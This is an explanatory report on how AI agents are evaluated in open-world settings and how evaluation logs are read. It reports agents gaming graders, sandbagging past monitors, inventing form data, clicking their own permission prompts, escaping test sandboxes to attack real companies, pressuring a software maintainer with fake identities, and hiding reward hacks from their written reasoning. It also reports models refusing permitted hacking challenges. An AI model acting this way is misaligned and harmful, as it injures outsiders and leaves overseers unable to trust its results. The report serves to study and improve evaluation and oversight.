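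It is still unclear how often 2026 models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, partly because detection has become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can sandbag when told to without being caught, even by monitors designed to look for it, and that a model's actions alone may not show whether a poor result was deliberate. Transformer, a news site, quotes OpenAI as writing that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like, though his concern is not a measurement of how often this happens.

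Figures for sabotage, a related behaviour, are more encouraging. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no sabotage in its unprompted tests of Astra. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and Astra's output often mentioned being evaluated, so Apollo doesn't consider the low rates it found substantial evidence about how aligned the model is.

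### Does a success count if the model knew?

Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent that it was being evaluated, because they think hiding this from frontier models is increasingly "a lost cause". In their view, a success proves the capability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

This argument is sound if it claims only that the model can do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. A prompt that tells the model it is being tested usually meets that condition.

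Evaluators still need to check that a success is genuine, because a model that recognises a test might remember a published solution or work out how to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Recognising a test can also help the model because test problems usually have a solution, while real ones may not. On very hard hacking challenges, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

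A failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may have held back. Suppose a model with the ability succeeds in 90% of runs when it tries, and a model without it always fails. If both are equally likely at first, one failure by a model that tried lowers the probability that it has the ability from 50% to about 9%.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that a model with the ability would hold back in every run. The probability that such a model fails all n runs is

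P(n failures | able) = h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ,

where h is the chance that it holds back (0.3) and p is its success rate when it tries (0.9). After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is about 27%. After ten, it is still about 23%, and further runs barely change it. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeating the same test can't rule out consistent sandbagging. Evaluators need to change something that might stop the model holding back, such as by training it on correct examples.

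When a model succeeds at a task it knows is a test, that success is also weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Kapoor and colleagues' agent knew that the researchers were counting its unnecessary requests for help, so the count doesn't show how often it would ask a normal user. Awareness can also make a model's behaviour look worse. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

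AISI ran into this problem when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the runs would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

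The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study of open-weight models in which doing this had little or no effect on their answers. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model that mentions a test may therefore still behave as usual, so the mention alone isn't a reason to discard the run.

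### Reporting awareness

Models now often say they are being tested in some evaluations, but the rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest effort. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, Astra made them in 9.6% of the tasks.

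The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report voiced awareness alongside the results and discuss how it might affect their validity. For an open-ended probe, a useful account would include:

- the share of runs in which the model voiced awareness, or, for a single run, the passages where it did so
- whether the awareness came before the decisive action and appeared to influence it
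- the results with and without the affected runs
- what the evaluators had told the model about the test
- the definition of awareness they used, and who or what applied it

A stricter definition of test awareness can give a considerably lower rate for the same logs. *Value Leakage* (2026) scores awareness from 1 (no sign) to 5 (clear recognition) and counts any score of 4 or more. Comments about a "sandbox" or "artificial scenario" count even if the model never mentions a formal evaluation. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about tests became so elaborate that it was hard to say whether they thought they were in one.

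Evaluators can compare results with and without the runs in which a model voiced awareness of being tested, as OpenAI did when it replayed coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had voiced this awareness. The improvement therefore didn't depend on those tasks. However, this check can't remove runs in which a model recognised the test but didn't say so.

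A model could plausibly recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of such recognition in the internal activations of all six open-weight models it examined. The best detector for each model scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the signal was real but far from reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models can identify a particular test, which evaluators could use before a run to find obvious clues.

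A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influences its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question. In its written reasoning, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then it gave the correct answer. If evaluators find no mention of a test in the log, they should report only that the model didn't mention one, because it may still have been aware of the test.

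## Running a probe in a real environment

When an agent works outside a sandbox, it deals with companies and people who never agreed to take part in a test. Evaluators must give it enough access to do the task, decide when to help, and be able to stop it. The App Store run by Kapoor and colleagues is a good example to follow from start to finish because they documented each step, including their own misjudgements. It was the first experiment in CRUX, a series of open-world evaluations they plan to run regularly.

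### The App Store run

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to build a simple iPhone app and complete every stage of publication that Apple doesn't require a person to do. It ran in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold that can use a web browser and keep working for days. The team gave it a virtual Mac (a simulated computer running inside another one) with administrator rights, and let it see the screen and control the interface. They also set up a Gmail account for writing to Apple, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and an Apple Developer account, which Apple requires a person to open.

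The team first did two dry runs, in which the agent built an app and prepared it for submission. The team did not contact Apple during these runs, to avoid filling its review queue with test apps. The dry runs exposed several faults in the scaffold, which the team fixed. They also showed that on-screen permission requests are a weak safeguard against an agent that controls the mouse. When a command stalled because the Mac was waiting for someone to click "Allow", the agent took a screenshot and clicked the button itself.

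In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

All but about $25 of the $991 total went on checking whether Apple had replied. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes, but Kapoor and colleagues had changed this to every 5 minutes, which they later recognised had raised the cost significantly. The agent then reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter daily notes. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. An hour of checking a dummy status page in a dry run would have revealed the high cost without involving Apple.

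### Recording the help

The team stepped in five times during the run.

| What people did | Why the agent needed it | Counted against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the Apple Developer account | Apple's sign-in requirements | No |
| Approved a two-factor authentication request | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive requests | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The software had crashed | No |
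| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | No |
| Suggested reusing login details | The agent couldn't find details it already had | Yes |

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. The last intervention is also debatable. After the suggestion, the agent found an access key where it expected one and used it to resume checking, without signing in. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a failure of memory management rather than a gap in capability. That is reasonable if the question is whether the agent can handle Apple's login system. But a ten-day task also tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has, so they were right to count the failure.

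The table doesn't include the agent's most revealing mistake, which was to fill in Apple's review form with a phone number reserved for fictional use. Asking for a real number would have been better behavior, but it would have raised the total to six. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent they would count avoidable requests may have encouraged it to invent the number. A low intervention count can therefore mean that an agent worked independently or that it guessed when it should have asked, so evaluators need to look for guesses as well as requests.

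Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording precisely when, why and how people step in. A useful entry, written at the time, would contain:

- the time, and what the agent was trying to do
- whether the agent asked for help or someone stepped in unprompted
- the exact words or action
- the cause: an outside rule, a fault in the set-up, or the agent's own mistake
- what the agent did next

It is best to decide what caused a problem before anyone knows whether the run will succeed. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to blame the set-up for any problem in a run that ended well.

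### When help changes the finding

Most of the help in the App Store run removed obstacles. In a March 2026 experiment, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist and member of the CRUX team, gave help that changed what the result could show.

The task in Papailiopoulos's *Can You Train a Computer?* was to build a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that works as a simple computer. This computer has only one instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, that is sufficient to write any program. Each pass through the network had to carry out one instruction. The agents could train the network or set its internal numbers by hand, but they couldn't write the instruction into it as ordinary code. To pass, the network needed 99% accuracy on tests ranging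 from single steps to whole programs.

In the first round, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, received the same prompt. Both tried training and failed. Codex then moved more and more of the calculation into ordinary code around the network, and this version passed the tests. This is reward hacking: satisfying the grader without doing the intended task. Claude Code tried a similar shortcut, but when Papailiopoulos asked whether the result was a real transformer, it answered no. It then built a real one by hand that passed every test with 4 layers, compared with the 9 that Papailiopoulos's own research group had needed.

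Claude Code produced its legitimate version only after an expert challenged the first one, so Kapoor and colleagues aren't quite right to describe this round as fully autonomous. Claude Code also hadn't trained the network, the step Papailiopoulos most wanted to see.

In the second round, Papailiopoulos guided both agents, sending 22 messages to Claude Code and about 26 to Codex. The content of the messages was very different, so the totals are a poor measure of how much help each agent had. He mostly told Codex to train for longer, try a bigger model and not give up. He corrected Claude Code when it broke the rules, and also gave it ideas about the design. One was to split numbers into bytes, which reduced the number of distinct symbols the network had to handle from about 65,000 to 256. He calls this arguably the most important reason the training worked.

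Claude Code's trained network got all of about 3,700 unseen single steps right, and more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on programs it had never seen run in full. Codex didn't reach the 99% threshold, and it kept its hard-coded shortcuts even after being told to remove them. But Codex was attempting a harder version, with values up to about 8 million instead of 127.

Papailiopoulos would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded, because too many things differed to tell which one mattered. The experiment shows that such a network can be trained, and that Claude Code could do all the engineering while an expert helped choose the direction. It doesn't show that Claude Code would have thought of using bytes without the hint. To test how much the hint mattered, an evaluator could start new runs of both agents, some with the hint in the prompt and some without, and send no further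 messages. The corrections also mattered, because without them Claude Code might have submitted another network that only appeared to do the task.

### People outside the experiment

The App Store run placed a small burden on Apple's staff, who had to review one app. The larger concern was that spammers might use the same method, so Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing their results.

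AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, made heavier demands on strangers. It gives several agents their own computers, email accounts and a shared chat, then sets them goals such as raising money for charity. In October 2025, the goal was to reduce global poverty. According to the project's timeline on AI Digest, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations and received no replies. They later sent more than 120 emails to promote a puzzle game. A language model wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain errors.

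The project's organisers reported that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to such organisations and to games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes these findings. It also describes how, that Christmas Day, an agent with the goal to "do random acts of kindness" sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious.

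Willison objects mainly to the organisers letting agents take up strangers' time without a person reviewing the emails first, and less to the mistakes in them. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that agents need email for people to observe them doing real work such as organising an event. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and Binksmith conceded that they should probably have done so sooner.

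Binksmith's argument justifies giving the agents email accounts, but it doesn't justify letting every message go out without a person reading it first. Three hundred emails in two weeks is about 21 a day, few enough for one person to check. Withdrawing the accounts might not have been enough, because an agent with a browser could register for another one, as Willison came to recognise.

### Tests that reached real systems

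In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and the UK's AISI disclosed more serious incidents, in which models had entered or tried to attack real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Testers often switch off a model's cyber safeguards for such tests to measure its underlying ability.

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. In other cases, models had internet access by mistake. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A misconfiguration at the testing company Irregular also affected Anthropic and OpenAI. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests, according to a report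 quoted by Willison (2026).

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 6 of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public registry for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no other incidents as serious.

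Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems they could attack. In July, it considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

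The September assessment is more convincing because Anthropic tested its explanation. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 usually continued even when it had clearer evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

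The AISI incident was different because the testers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

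Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one came from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't reliable rates for either model because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Some of the instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks this probably pushed them towards breaking the rules, although agents also broke them in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named permitted and forbidden systems but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

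### What a test environment needs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Several of them respond directly to the summer's failures:

- **Isolation.** Cyber tests run without internet access by default, and someone checks this before every evaluation. Under close supervision, and with no internet connection, the tested model first looks for ways out of the sandbox.
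- **A solvable task.** Testers confirm that the agent can complete the task within the rules.
- **Explicit limits.** The prompt names the permitted targets and actions. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
- **Live monitoring.** A program or another model follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes beyond its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

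None of these measures is enough alone. The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that clear limits can prevent some attacks, but Mythos 5's behaviour shows why testers shouldn't depend on such limits. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

Monitoring can also fail if it relies too much on what the agent writes. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the original incidents, those that blocked actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, it accepted the argument that everything was simulated.

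Monitoring speed also matters. Kapoor and colleagues checked their agent once a day and noticed that it had stalled, but they found the invented phone number only in a later review. A daily check would probably have missed the hour in which Mythos 5's software was public. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend a second agent that watches the first and reports anything unusual as it happens.

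An open-world evaluation that needs real services can't be fully isolated. A sandbox with an open internet connection mainly protects the tester. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, yet they still targeted outsiders. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer controls over what agents can reach.

For a task like the App Store run, evaluators could allow connections only to Apple, GitHub and the agent's mailbox, hold outgoing emails until a person has read them, and set a spending limit. They could also leave the final step to a person, as Apple's rules already required. These restrictions make the test less realistic, and an agent might fail because it couldn't reach a useful website. To reduce that problem, evaluators can log blocked requests, approve the reasonable ones, and record each approval as an intervention.

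Before the run begins, evaluators should write down what will trigger an emergency stop. Reasonable triggers are that the agent contacts a person or system outside the agreed list, that it tries to gain access nobody granted, or that the monitor itself fails. Someone with the authority to end the run has to be available whenever the agent is working, including at night.

Evaluators may need to do more than stop the agent. AISI halted all related evaluations, isolated the machines, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. Removing that material also protects later runs, because another agent might find it. If evaluators stop a run for safety, they shouldn't count it as a failure at the task, because the agent might have finished by legitimate means. They should report how far the agent had got and why they stopped it.

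## Reading the logs

An agent can pass a test through skill or a shortcut, and it can fail because it lacks the skill or because the test is broken. Evaluators usually have to read the log to find out which happened.

Kirgis and colleagues divide a complete log into three parts:

- Inputs: the task and its rules, the agent's tools, the conditions that end the run, and any standing instructions from the scaffold or the model's provider.
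- Execution: the agent's reasoning at each step, its actions, the output of its tools, and any errors.
- Outputs: the reason the run ended, the final answer, and the grading, including what the grader saw and the rules it applied.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also covers background data such as timings and token counts, which can reveal a problem before anyone reads the text.

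Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The same score can have quite different explanations.

| Result | What the log shows | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The agent traced the bug and corrected it | Skill |
| Pass | The agent copied the repair from a later version of the program | Shortcut |
| Fail | The agent changed the wrong part of the program | Lack of skill |
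| Fail | The repair worked, but a fault in the grader rejected it | Broken test |

An incomplete log may not show whether copying the repair broke a rule. To judge that, a reader needs the full instructions, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. Small details matter too. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the agents a file path containing the word "benchmark".

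### Passes that don't show the skill

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report two kinds: looking up the answer, and reward hacking, which they call grader gaming. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, agents succeeded by using answers they found online in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, in 0.1% of logs agents passed by consulting newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% they passed through tricks such as disabling a check. The highest figure was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must exploit known software flaws.

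NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes how GPT-5 downloaded a published solution to a Cybench challenge and searched it for text in the format of the answer. In another case, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead kept sending it random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped.

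People confirmed each of these successes, but they may have missed others, so the shares are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tested tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none of the guesses was right.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 interfering with the grading of its work. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the running grader for the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 altered the grading code to give every solution a perfect score.

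o3 did this sort of thing in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of METR's software tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. An average across many tasks therefore says very little about a probe with only one. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffold was different.

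Asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in METR's test. When METR asked afterwards whether o3's plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, the model's answer was no in all ten trials. Stating the rules still helps, because a clear rule makes a violation easier to recognise.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date, but Codex showed the same behaviour in the 2026 transformer experiment when it moved its calculations into ordinary code. NIST mentions a useful way to look for it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks with tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

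An agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has shown some ability, but it may not be the ability being claimed. GPT-5 showed that it could find a solution on the web, which is useful, but a company with an unfamiliar flaw in its own software would have no published solution to find.

### Failures that hide the skill

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made HCAST underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points, but either would be large enough to change a comparison between two leading models.

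In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks behind its time-horizon estimates and updated 53, usually because the tasks had confusing descriptions, allowed reward hacking or had scoring errors.

Refusals and faulty set-ups are harder to notice because the grader may be working correctly. UK AISI examined 6,390 logs in which nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted 71 hacking challenges. For one anonymous model, about 30% of the logs were around 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered with the tool for submitting answers. These attempts counted as failures, although the model never engaged with the task. Across its 710 attempts, it called the submission tool 60,000 times.

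The same logs showed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high". A pass rate would not have revealed this elicitation problem either.

### Half the tasks in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues' study of τ-Bench Airline shows how far broken tasks can distort a result. In this benchmark, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts.

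The researchers began with tasks that almost no agent passed, and with tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They used these cases to write a rubric, a set of written rules for classifying a log. A failed run pointed to a faulty task only if it met all of these conditions:

- The agent had followed the airline's policy.
- It had done what the customer asked, on a reasonable reading.
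- The best explanation for the failure was an answer key that contradicted the policy or the database, or instructions with more than one sensible meaning.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, and the researchers then checked every task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth that differed between the answer key and the database.

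Without those 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was 48% below the corrected one, hence the claim that the test understated pass^5 by nearly 50%. If both figures are simple averages over tasks, pass^5 on the faulty half was only about 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8, so hardly any agent could pass those tasks consistently.

Removing tasks that agents fail will raise any average, so the result depends on whether the 25 tasks were broken or only hard. The best evidence that they were broken comes from a team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark separately. Kirgis and colleagues found its work only after finishing their own. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50. This supports the main finding well, though several tasks remain debatable. The corrected 40.0% is the agents' score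 on the sound tasks. It is not an estimate of how they would score with the rest repaired, because the repaired tasks might be harder or easier.

GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers confirmed, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Without human review, GPT-5 would also have thrown out 12 sound tasks and Sonnet 4.5 would have thrown out 9.

The logs also showed a weakness that the pass^5 scores had hidden. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the airline's agent to break policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund.

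### Building a scanner in seven steps

Reading every log by hand is rarely possible, so evaluators use scanners, which are programs or models that search logs for a defined pattern. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for building a scanner and illustrate them throughout with one that detects refusals.

1. **Define the purpose.** The team had run the 40 Cybench challenges ten times each. Before interpreting the scores, they wanted to know whether anything had made the results invalid.
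2. **Organise the logs.** They put the logs in a searchable database, removed empty and incomplete runs, and gave the scores and labels a common format.
3. **Explore them.** Scores were unexpectedly low, so the team read some of the low-scoring logs. Several agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway.
4. **Refine the question.** "Can we trust these results?" became "Did refusals cause the failures?" The team listed signs to look for, such as an open refusal or a drift into side activities.
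5. **Build the scanner.** They asked a language model to sort each log into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). The scanner read whole logs, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on 10 and then 20 logs, it sometimes began working on the hacking challenge instead of classifying the log, so the team made its instructions clearer.
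6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled a set of logs by hand and compared those labels with the scanner's. The check also exposed a gap in the definitions. Some agents had given up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable, so the team added this to indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.
7. **Use the results.** The team counted refusals for each model. They could also have repeated the affected runs with more elicitation.

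During the third step, the team tried a much simpler scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, including some clear ones, because models phrase refusals in different ways and the wording changes from one generation to the next. Adding more terms would catch more refusals, but a word like "dangerous" can easily appear in a hacking challenge when the model isn't refusing. A keyword search also can't identify an agent that works on something else without saying so.

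Keyword search works well for fixed phrases, including error messages such as "command not found", which have the same wording every time. In UK AISI's study, it was enough to show that two models often gave blunt, repetitive refusals. But three other models kept claiming that a task was impossible or giving the user instructions, and the researchers needed a language model to measure that.

In validation, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting refusals and chose the right category for 99.0% of logs. These figures are better as an illustration than as a benchmark for other scanners, because Dubois and colleagues aren't consistent about how many logs they used or which model did the scanning. They also checked the revised definition against the same logs that had prompted the revision, so the second check was less independent. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping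 a separate set of logs for the final check, just as evaluators hold back test items when tuning a prompt.

Refusals are also relatively easy to recognise, but a reward hack can look like a clever solution to anyone who doesn't know what the task's designer intended. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner CAISI used, in which three models read each log along with the original score, the intended solution, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Each model had to cite the relevant messages and rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. NIST found that supplying the intended solution made the scanner more reliable. An open-ended probe often has no intended solution, so the evaluators have to write down beforehand which methods they would accept.

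Even when a scanner works, the correlations it finds may not be causal. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Checking may well help, but easier tasks may also be easier to check. To separate these explanations, evaluators would have to run the same tasks with and without a way of checking.

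### False alarms and missed cases

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 logs contain a reward hack, and that the scanner flags 90% of those logs (its recall) and 5% of the rest (its false-alarm rate). It would then flag 18 logs that contain a hack and 49 that don't.

| | Reward hack | No reward hack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
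| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged logs (27%) contain a hack. The scanner is still useful because people can read 67 logs instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 cases. But the share of logs it flags, 6.7%, overstates the true rate of reward hacking, which is 2%.

Evaluators who know the scanner's error rates can correct for them:

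p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Here q is the share of logs flagged (0.067), f is the false-alarm rate (0.05), r is the recall (0.90), and p is the estimated true share. The formula gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is correct. However, the estimate is very sensitive to f when cases are rare. If the evaluators believed the false-alarm rate was 4%, they would estimate about 31 cases, compared with about 8 if they believed it was 6%. For rare behaviour, reading every flagged log is safer than relying on the correction.

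The two missed cases are harder to deal with, because someone who read 100 of the 933 unflagged logs at random would have about an 80% chance of finding neither. A different kind of scanner may find more. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared a model that read logs with a simple search for suspiciously high scores. Of the five known reward hacks, both methods found two, only the model found another two, and only the search found the fifth.

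How much a missed case matters depends on what the evaluators want to claim. If they are looking for rare and serious actions, such as an agent deleting a database, missing one is much worse than a false alarm. A person can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be all the evidence such an analysis needs. A missed case is also much worse than a false alarm when a probe reports a single success, because an undetected shortcut could invalidate the whole finding. Even weak suspicions are therefore worth investigating.

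False alarms matter more when evaluators use a scanner to decide which failures not to count. In the τ-Bench study, wrongly flagging a sound task as broken would have removed it from the score and raised the average of any agent that had failed it. When evaluators use a scanner to estimate how often something happens, or whether it affects success, both false alarms and missed cases can bias the estimate.

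### Long logs and unwritten shortcuts

Many of the logs in UK AISI's study contained more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a log of that length takes 40 minutes to read. If all 6,390 logs had been that long, reading them would have taken one person about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

Evaluators therefore have to choose what to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Evaluators can also learn a good deal from the start and end of a log and from the few messages on either side of an important decision. In a single long probe, a reader could begin with the final submission, every request for help, and each point where the agent changed its plan. A close reading of the submission form in the App Store run would have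 revealed the phone number the agent invented.

Language models can read logs much faster than people can, but they tend to miss details in the middle of long texts. Splitting the log into sections helps them find a single event, such as a disabled test. It helps less when the evidence is spread out, for example when an agent claims on the ninth day to have done something that it abandoned on the second. Dubois and colleagues list how a log's length affects a scanner's reliability as an open question.

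Another objection is that reading logs is expensive, because a strong model may have to read logs of a million tokens several times while evaluators refine the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading for one behaviour is easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. They don't measure this. The second claim is plausible when nobody knows why an agent failed, but less so when evaluators want to know how often it fails, because estimating that takes more runs.

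A more serious limit is that the agent's written reasoning may leave out what it did. METR found o3's reasoning encouragingly open. It built a classifier to detect reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR reviewed the flagged examples and found that the reasoning matched o3's visible output. But the classifier flagged those examples partly based on the reasoning, so they can't show how many hacks the reasoning left out.

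METR also warned that developers who penalise detected cheating may teach models to hide it. A Google training run later gave some evidence for this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

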